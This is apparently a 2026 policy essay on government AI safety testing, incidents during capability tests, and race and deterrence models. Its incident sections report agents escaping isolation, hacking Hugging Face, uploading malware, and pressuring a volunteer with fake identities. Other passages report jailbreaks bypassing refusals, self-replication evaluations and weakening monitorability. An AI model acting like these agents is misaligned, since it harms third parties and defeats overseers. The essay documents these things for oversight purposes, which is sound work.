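The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage it completes on the way to a working attack, and the last stage lets the attacker run any program on the target. The other test, a cyber range called "The Last Ones", simulates a company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives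 the average ExploitBench score for leading American models, and the other figures come from NIST.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks that ended in a full takeover, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 (average) |
| Average step reached in the cyber range, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts at the range | – | 1 | 6 and 7 (best two models) |

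Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, a success rate of 10 percent. Because luck matters a lot in so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, running from 0.25 percent to 44.5 percent. If the model's true chance of success per attempt were 44.5 percent, it would still have about a one in 40 chance of succeeding no more than once in ten attempts. If its true chance were 0.25 percent, it would have about the same chance of succeeding at least once. Kimi K3 could therefore be a model that almost never completes the attack or one that completes it nearly half the time.

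For a model with seven successes, the same method gives an interval from 35 to 93 percent, which overlaps with Kimi K3's. The gap is probably real even though the intervals overlap. If two models were equally good and had eight successes between them in 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as one and seven would happen only about 2 percent of the time. However, these attempts don't establish how large the gap is.

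NIST and UK AISI also draw error bars differently. NIST's charts show 95 percent intervals, while UK AISI usually draws one standard error on each side, which covers the true value only about two-thirds of the time. UK AISI calculates the standard error by taking the standard deviation of the model's success rates across tasks and dividing it by the square root of the number of tasks. With 100 tasks, an average success rate of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error would be 4 points. UK AISI would draw a bar from 46 to 54 percent, and NIST would draw one from about 42 to 58 percent.

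The error bars on these results don't account for the differences between the tests and real networks. "The Last Ones" is easier than a real network because it has no defenders, doesn't penalize setting off alarms, and contains a route to the target that its designers built in. NIST concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had told it to and given it access. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited which tests the institutes could run. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models.

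### Stronger models, uneven safeguards

UK AISI's trends report combines two years of tests and doesn't name the models. In early 2024, models completed just over 10 percent of hacking tasks suited to someone early in their career. By late 2025, the best averaged 50 percent, and one had completed tasks that normally need a decade of experience. The length of hacking tasks that models could finish was doubling roughly every eight months. In biology and chemistry, the best models outscored experts with doctorates. On questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, experts scored 44 percent and the top models scored almost 90 percent higher, at a little over 80 percent.

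These results soon became outdated. The report described models as still struggling with realistic multi-stage attacks, but by July 2026, four publicly available closed models had completed "The Last Ones".

UK AISI also tested some abilities that a model would need to escape human control. It used 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, such as buying computing power and copying a model onto it. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They did well at obtaining money and computers, but worse at installing themselves on the computers and staying there. UK AISI had seen no model try to replicate without being told to.

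The results on safeguards are the least reassuring. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Its experts needed ten minutes to break one model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break those of another leading model released six months later. That is progress, but protections were often much weaker outside biology and in models whose developers had put less effort into them. More capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness.

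A test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, suggests that ordinary safeguards remained weak in 2026. That spring, GAO staff covertly prompted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with terrorist attacks, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that November. Two chatbots gave information for building a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two for attacking the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours to produce a plan. The prompts triggered safeguards every time, including refusals and account suspensions, but staff got around them with common techniques.

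GAO went further than most testers in checking the answers, using research, surveillance and interviews with experts to confirm that the plans were feasible. The results can't be used to rank the chatbots because each was tested with only one kind of attack. GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but said the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. Its summary mentions no comparison group using a search engine, so GAO judged the time saved rather than measuring it. Company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

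### Which findings led to a fix

The best public evidence of repairs comes from the companies. In September 2025, OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. A skilled attacker could have used them to take over the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack, which worked about half the time, combined conventional software flaws with a method of hijacking the AI model. Few testing teams are good at both kinds of attack. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

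UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes and to others by retraining the filters that screen conversations. Anthropic reported similar work that month. Both institutes had tested successive versions of Anthropic's filters, and one universal jailbreak led the company to redesign the safeguards instead of just blocking that technique.

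Anthropic also built a filter for nuclear weapons questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration and the Energy Department's laboratories. The company said in August 2025 that the filter distinguished worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests, and that it was already using it on Claude. The figure may not apply in ordinary use, where students and power engineers vastly outnumber people trying to build a bomb.

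These repairs put government testers on the second rung of the ladder. It is harder to say how many would have happened without government testing. The case that it was needed is strongest for the nuclear filter, because the filter depended on government secrets. It is next strongest for the two flaws CAISI found, which OpenAI had missed but an outside researcher might have found later. It is weakest for ordinary jailbreaks, which companies also pay private experts to look for. UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, but that total doesn't show how many the companies would have missed.

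Fixing a flaw in a closed model protects people only until an open model matches its abilities. UK AISI found in 2026 that leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

There is much less evidence that government findings have delayed or blocked releases than that they have led to repairs. In their 2025 accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic described repairs but did not mention delaying a release because of a government finding. The Trump administration's reported rejections of models would be much stronger interventions, but nobody has published the test results behind them.

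### When models under test attacked real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that models had attacked real people or organizations during hacking tests. Only UK AISI's was a government test. The tests were meant to measure how well models could hack, so the testers had turned off or reduced the usual safeguards.

The largest incident began inside OpenAI. The company was running many copies of an unreleased model as separate agents and intended them to have no internet access or contact with one another. The agents found weaknesses in a shared internal service that let them leave each other messages and get online, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some were stuck on their tasks and looked for answers elsewhere. Starting July 10, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gaining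 full control of one server and obtaining a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security alarm did not go off until July 19, and the company connected the two events a day later. One of its teams had noticed the agents' messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. The test itself probably made things worse. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages were among these.

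Anthropic found four incidents, mostly by searching old transcripts. In each, the testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. The company at first described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real.

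UK AISI's incident happened between July 25 and 28. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and gave them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

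Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, overstepping in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3 percent). Ordinary error bars would be wrong for these rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind public messages and accounts, which later agents found and used.

UK AISI had contributed to the problem. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. OpenAI noted that the instructions named several systems as out of bounds but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. UK AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. But some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. Another outside tester announced further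 incidents on the same day as UK AISI, and some of those attacks succeeded, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers remove safeguards, set very hard tasks and let it keep trying for hours. These conditions can also encourage a model to overstep, and the score doesn't show whether it did. An agent that deceived a stranger and still failed the task would get the same zero as one that gave up. UK AISI described the behavior in its incident as the kind it exists to uncover, but it found that behavior by accident, three days after it began, through an alarm about unusual network traffic rather than the test results. It deserves credit for stopping every run within an hour of the alarm and publishing what went wrong.

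Testing behavior directly is harder, but UK AISI already does some of it. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 covers the institute's tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. After its own incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so the result doesn't show what they would do if they thought it was real. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which reads models' written reasoning, would have missed the original incident because it would also have accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation.

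UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By October 1, with help from the NCSC, it had restricted internet access and added live monitoring, and was able to resume most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later that month, the institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models. It proposed working with developers on better practices and said it was not seeking to impose requirements.

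Live monitoring may become less reliable. UK AISI has been tracking the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving model, such as whether its written reasoning reveals what it is doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in December that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

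## The arguments for and against security framing, and models of a race

If models are becoming harder to monitor, as UK AISI has found, the people who try to catch dangerous behavior will need better methods, more time or both. Security agencies mostly supply methods. Since 2023, several groups have proposed pausing some AI development to allow more time, though their proposals differ widely in what would stop and for how long.

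### Proposals to stop or slow down

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading laboratories did not pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still thinks a slowdown made little sense then. He argues that the models were too weak to deceive people much or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time.

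In October 2025, the institute organized a statement that went much further. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would vastly outperform people at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Unlike the 2023 pause, which would have expired on a set date even if nobody had used the time well, the prohibition would end only when both conditions were met, so it could last forever.

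Employees of the AI companies made a milder request on July 28, 2026, in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The letter asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technical methods and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted a way to slow down if that ever became necessary, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already paused his company's training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. He said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare for each new level of ability, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum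 grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September, Amodei argued that it was time to slow down. AI was helping to create its successors faster, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators could check any promise to slow down. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and speed limits, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

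In November, Amodei (2026) turned some of this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One provision would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, while Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait on its own, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The company also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and work on alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

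Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down and to keep the export controls that hold China back. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his answer to people who worry about China as being that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. So people on either side of the argument over security framing can want both to slow down and to stay ahead.

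Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, described each AI company as unwilling to slow down without some assurance that its competitors would not take advantage. He added that many people in the industry consider an indefinite pause impractical because they think somebody will invent the technology sooner or later. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but doubted that the industry should police itself, especially at the suggestion of the company that was winning. The White House seemed less worried about self-policing. At the end of September it agreed on a voluntary accord with the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

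### The case for security framing

Security framing means treating advanced AI mainly as a matter of adversaries, theft, attack and strategic advantage. One argument for it is that governments, unlike companies, can make everybody wait. The US president has unusually broad legal powers over national security, and the government can stop exports of advanced chips and block foreign purchases of American companies on security grounds. A mandatory limit on the pace of AI development would need a new law, but officials who already control chip exports would have a head start in enforcing it.

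Appeals to security also attract votes and money. In 2022, when both parties were worried about China, Democrats and some Republicans passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with more than $50 billion for the semiconductor industry. Presidents Biden and Trump disagreed about much of AI policy, but both ordered tests for hacking. Work on bias ended with the change of government. However, politicians who spend generously on competing with China may spend very little on testing American models. The American institute's budget was tiny compared with the billions for chip factories.

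Agencies also have knowledge that companies cannot get by hiring. The best example so far is the filter Anthropic built with the nuclear weapons laboratories. Something similar may be possible for parts of biology and the methods of foreign hackers.

The case for protecting weights is stronger still, and people who want a slowdown should accept it too. Suppose an American company finishes a model and waits three months before using it. If a foreign service steals the model in the first week, it can use the model for the rest of the wait, perhaps without any safeguards, and the delay slows only the American company. Anthropic's six-week delay partly reflects this concern, since the company spent some of that time securing weights.

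The most ambitious argument is that a secure lead gives developers time for safety work. A developer six months ahead can spend five of them on tests and repairs and still finish first, while a developer a week ahead cannot. Anthropic has argued for tighter controls on China's access to computing power, warning that otherwise authoritarian governments could end up setting the norms for AI. But safety work uses up the lead, and a country that instead uses its six months to get further ahead has gained no time for safety. Anyone who defends the lead as a safety measure should therefore be willing to say when the country would use it for safety work.

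### Objections and replies

Securitization theory describes what changes when officials call something a security problem. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Somebody, usually a political leader, presents an issue as a threat to the existence of something valuable (the "referent object"). If the relevant audience accepts the claim, leaders can take emergency measures that would normally be unacceptable, such as secrecy or suspending ordinary rules. The process can succeed whether or not the threat is real. The three scholars generally preferred to return issues to normal politics, where people can argue over drawbacks and alternatives.

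The theory doesn't favor supporters of a pause, because they also describe a threat to existence and ask for an exceptional measure, a ban on an entire line of research. The two sides differ in the referent object, meaning what they want to protect, so calling AI a security issue settles less than either side tends to assume. If officials want to protect the country's position, the threat is China, and the emergency measures are export controls and faster military adoption. If they want to protect humanity, the threat is the technology itself, and the same emergency powers could slow it down.

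Critics first complain that the security framing, as American officials use it, leads to secrecy, so voters can't object to decisions they never hear about. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) add that a secret government project to build superintelligence would give its controllers so much power at home that democratic checks might not survive. Defenders reply that companies keep secrets too, and that without the agencies the public might know even less. But outsiders can examine sensitive work without publishing all of it, as Anthropic's embedded evaluators are supposed to do.

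Critics also argue that people who look for enemies neglect accidents. The June order is good evidence for this, since the only test it sets up is for hacking. Yet concerns about enemies and accidents overlap most in hacking, because the same defenses work against criminals and runaway agents. A security body can also go further if its government lets it, as UK AISI has with alignment. The neglect seems likely to be worst for flaws that do no visible damage to anyone's network, such as a model's tendency to quietly do poor work on the safety of its successor.

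Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, make a different objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that talk of an arms race is weakening the standards that dangerous technologies have to meet. They distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will accept, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. No legislature or regulator has settled either one for AI, so developers decide for themselves how safe their systems must be. They expect this to lead to unreliable AI in weapons and critical infrastructure, which an adversary could exploit, so a policy meant to protect national security would end up harming it.

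Their main historical example is Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped develop the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Starr believed President Truman was right to use it, but he still thought that technologists in a democracy should measure risks and leave others to decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended a ceiling of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life.

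A 1 percent chance per decade of an AI disaster that killed everyone would be ten times Starr's ceiling, since it equals about 0.1 percent a year, or 1,000 expected deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably not welcome this calculation, because they regard existential risk from AI as speculative and accuse some AI safety organizations of using it to lower standards. Their criticism therefore applies to parts of the pause movement as well as to the Pentagon.

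Starr's career also provides a reply to them. He developed his methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so a country can evidently compete and keep strict thresholds at the same time. The problem they identify comes mainly from having no threshold, and a government could adopt one without giving up the security framing. The June order shows that the United States is far from doing so, because it sets a threshold for which models officials examine but no limit on the risk a model may pose.

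The remaining objection is that security framing can create the race its supporters fear. If American officials say that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world, Chinese officials may believe them and speed up, which confirms the American fear. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers it likely that the race will intensify as the technology gets closer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Defenders of the framing answer that China may be racing already, whatever Americans say, and that a country confident in its lead can relax. Both effects are plausible, and a simple mathematical model shows how they trade off.

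### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

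A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so it doesn't mind who wins when e = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let the leader be ahead by D. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To win, the second team has to make up the whole gap by taking fewer precautions, so its safety must fall just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the second team, because that is the chance that its AI works. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the second team gets s(1 − e). It will hold back as long as

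s(1 − e) ≥ s − D.

Subtracting s from both sides gives −se ≥ −D, so s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so it chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.25 without giving the second team a reason to race. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.05, which makes winning worth 0.05. Holding back is worth 0.25 × 0.2, which is also 0.05, so the second team gains nothing by racing. If the leader instead chose safety of 0.6, the second team could win with safety of almost 0.4. Holding back would be worth only 0.12 to it, so the second team would race.

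| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (D/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

Doubling the lead reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the enmity. A government that starts in the first row and does both reaches complete safety. But security policy may well raise both the lead and the enmity, and the effect on risk then depends on the ratio of lead to enmity. Suppose a country starts with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, and its policies increase the lead by half but double the enmity. It moves from the third row to the fourth, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 62.5 percent even though its lead has grown.

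This gives a rough way to rank security measures. Protecting weights keeps the lead from shrinking and probably angers a rival very little, since a rival can't openly complain that theft has become harder. Export controls may protect the lead just as well, but China resents them. Speeches about dominating the world raise enmity without helping the lead. A hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House and China agreed to in September 2026, doesn't affect the lead and may lower enmity a little.

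The size of D depends on the closest competitor, which need not be foreign. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the second-best developer is also American, holding China back does not widen the leader's gap over its closest competitor. That gap also tends to shrink as more teams compete. If capabilities are spread evenly over a range, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of the range when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five. A law that binds all American companies could therefore do more for safety than a larger lead over China.

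The risk also depends on what the teams know, which complicates the complaint about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases: teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With two teams, enmity of 0.8 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, their formulas give a 62.5 percent chance of disaster in the first case, 78 percent in the second and 75 percent in the third. The first case is safest because no team can discover that it is in a close race and cut its precautions in response. On this view, a government that publishes a test showing a rival close behind may add to the danger. But secrecy also makes it harder to build trust, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, and trust reduces enmity.

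The model's numbers are not forecasts, since a lead of 0.2 doesn't correspond to any number of months. In the model, the race happens once, the winner takes everything, and each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. All teams are rational, feel the same enmity toward one another and agree about how bad a disaster would be. None would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, although some governments in history might have. No team can steal, sabotage, sign an agreement or learn to be safe with less loss of speed. That last restriction leaves out the most useful thing a testing agency can do, which is to find flaws quickly enough that precautions no longer take much time.

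### When a lead makes things worse

A larger lead never hurts in that model, but it can in the more elaborate model of rivalry between two states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). Over many rounds, each state gradually learns more about a technology and decides in each round whether to wait or deploy it. The most powerful version a state can build is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits will learn to use the technology more safely, unless its rival wins first.

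A state that is behind can still win by deploying a crude version of its AI early, and it will if it hates to lose and the crude version has a decent chance of working. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at less risk, so it becomes more careful. In the paper's analogy, a runner who is somewhat behind can win only by cutting a corner. Runners who are level have more to lose by cheating, and those who are far behind give up.

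In their main result, the outcome depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the weaker technology ends the race. When this product is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe. A tie is more dangerous than a lead when the product is moderate, but less dangerous when it is high. The result holds under certain conditions, such as little risk from using a technology below its full power. It also covers only the safest of the stable outcomes, so real states could do worse.

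For the United States, a modest lead over an able and frightened rival may therefore be the worst position. Trying to get so far ahead that the rival gives up would mean passing through this dangerous stage first, and a rival with China's engineers and money is unlikely to give up soon. Stafford and colleagues warn against choosing policy by the size of the gap alone. They suggest that reducing enmity may be a better aim, because lower enmity never increased the danger in their model.

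They also found that making a technology safer can backfire. In one example with enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if the chance of causing a disaster on each attempt is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind holds off, and above 20 percent the leader waits as well. An agency that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 percent would lead both to deploy, and could raise the total risk. Large enough improvements do help. Small ones are more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states would have deployed anyway. For testers, this means that a patch that makes a dangerous model look just safe enough to release could do more harm than leaving the flaw visible.

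### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that can't rely on a lead might try to stop anyone from getting too far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a situation like this may soon arise without anyone having planned it. The paper calls it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without expecting a ruinous reply. Data centers are large and hard to defend, so a state that saw a rival making a bid for superintelligence could threaten to sabotage the project, for instance by cyberattack. If each side expects the other to sabotage its project, neither has much reason to make a bid.

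The paper says it is describing a situation, not recommending attacks, and it calls on governments to keep that situation stable. The idea appeals to people who worry about loss of control because it could slow both sides without requiring them to trust each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that deterrence of this kind would slow each side's development, but doubts that the threat could stop progress permanently and warns of military escalation.

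MAIM is harder to run than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, but a state practicing MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds, based on intelligence about a project that may look much like an ordinary commercial one. It could act too late to stop the rival, or attack another country's industry by mistake. Both sides would also have to agree, at least tacitly, on which projects are off limits. As AI companies come to use their own models for much of their research, it gets harder to tell when ordinary product development has become a bid for superintelligence.

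MAIM also conflicts with the rest of security policy. It works only while AI projects remain vulnerable, but the American government has told agencies to defend data centers against foreign adversaries. If the defense succeeds, a worried rival loses its milder options. *Against racing to AGI* points out that deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Protecting a model's weights from spies while leaving the project open to saboteurs is hard, because both would often get in the same way. A government that wanted MAIM would therefore have to decide how much of its own protection to give up, and Congress seems very unlikely to vote for that.

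Another problem is that, in the simple race model, sabotaging only the leader shrinks its lead, D, so the leader can take fewer precautions without being overtaken. Sabotage helps if it slows both sides, or if fear of it makes them stop, but a single successful attack could leave two angry rivals almost tied.

### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of people who want to race and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. Advocates of a race believe that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. They also assume that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. If so, China and Russia have the same reason as the United States to fear coming second. They would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might take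 great risks to stop it, including attacking it before it was finished.

The paper considers three reasons a rival might not try to stop the project. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but advocates of racing assume that it does. It might not know about the project, but the project would probably be too big to hide. Or it might expect to win the race itself, in which case the race is close and America could well lose.

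They argue similarly that the stronger the reason to race, the greater the danger of losing control of the AI. An advantage can be decisive only if it arrives suddenly, since otherwise other countries would keep up, but a sudden jump in capability is also when developers would find it hardest to keep control. And a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its own makers if it escaped.

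This argument works well against anyone who holds both premises, but less well against an official who expects AI to bring a steady series of useful advantages and wants America to have more of them. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this official's view was dominant in American politics in 2024, although a congressional commission had recommended a program like the Manhattan Project. They argue that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. That distinction has become harder to maintain now that companies use their best commercial models to build better ones.

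Katzke and Futerman's alternative to a race depends on whether governments face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. In a trust dilemma, each side likes mutual restraint best and races only because it fears that the other will. Katzke and Futerman think governments face a trust dilemma, because a country that raced alone would still risk war, losing control of the AI and the end of its own democracy.

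Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 1 and being left behind at 0. If it thinks the other side will show restraint with probability p, the expected value of restraint is 3p and that of racing is 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. The government should hold back if p is at least one half. If officials come to see being left behind as a catastrophe worth −3, the expected value of restraint falls to 6p − 3, and they need to be at least 80 percent sure that the other side will show restraint. If racing alone were worth 4, more than mutual restraint, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and racing would be the better choice whatever the value of p.

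Constant warnings about losing to China have the same effect as the change from 0 to −3. Cooperation can still be rational, but it requires much more evidence about what the other side is doing. Companies are probably closer to the last case, as Martin suggested, because a company that raced alone could win the market without risking a military attack from its competitors. A law that applied to all companies would change their payoffs directly, but governments have no higher authority that could impose one on them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful than most and argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

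Any such agreement would need inspectors. Katzke and Futerman expected verification to be feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy, two conditions under which arms control has worked before. By late 2026, both conditions looked doubtful. Companies were selling the same models that they used to automate their research, and an inspector in a data center would have to find out what the computers were working on, not just confirm that they were there. The closest existing trial of such inspections is the embedding of evaluators at American companies, and nobody has proposed admitting Chinese evaluators.

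## What former officials say about competing with China

Whether the United States and China could jointly restrain AI development depends partly on how Chinese leaders would respond to a serious offer. A few former American officials have made them smaller offers in person. Most former officials who speak publicly want the United States to stay ahead in AI, but they disagree about what else it should do, with advice ranging from tighter limits on chip sales to a ban on superintelligence.

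### Compete and keep talking

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, calls his approach "managed competition". He thinks the United States should try to keep its lead while holding frequent, senior talks with Beijing to keep the rivalry from turning into a war. In mid-2025 he told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the plan was to "compete like hell" but manage the competition intensively. He did not want a cold war and rejected changing China's government as a goal.

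Sullivan gave the podcast several reasons for not wanting China to lead. He said China had planted malware in American infrastructure and was carrying out what was probably the largest peacetime military buildup in history. In 2019 it had also pressed the National Basketball Association to silence a team manager who supported protesters in Hong Kong. If the whole world relied on Chinese AI, he argued, Beijing could punish speech almost anywhere. These would be reasons to worry about a Chinese lead even without superintelligence.

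Jake Sullivan's main tool was export controls, under a policy he called "small yard, high fence". It barred American companies from selling China a short list of technologies with serious military uses, including the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, but left most other trade alone. He said in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026) that China has plenty of electricity, talent and data but lacks computing power. He therefore objected when Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip.

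Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, compared the controls to the American oil embargo that came before Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Sullivan replied that the chip ban is much narrower, and that China largely believes its own claim that it will soon make good chips itself, making the controls futile. But Sullivan also insists that the controls work, and if Chinese leaders come to agree with him, they will have more reason to feel cornered.

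Sullivan has better evidence from his time in office. He told The Wire China in early 2026 that narrow controls signaled restraint and that China's response, which included limits on exports of the metals gallium and germanium, was manageable. China retaliated much harder against Trump's 145 percent tariffs, which showed no such restraint. In the race model's terms, carefully limited controls may protect a lead without raising enmity much. But Sullivan helped design the controls, so he is judging his own policy.

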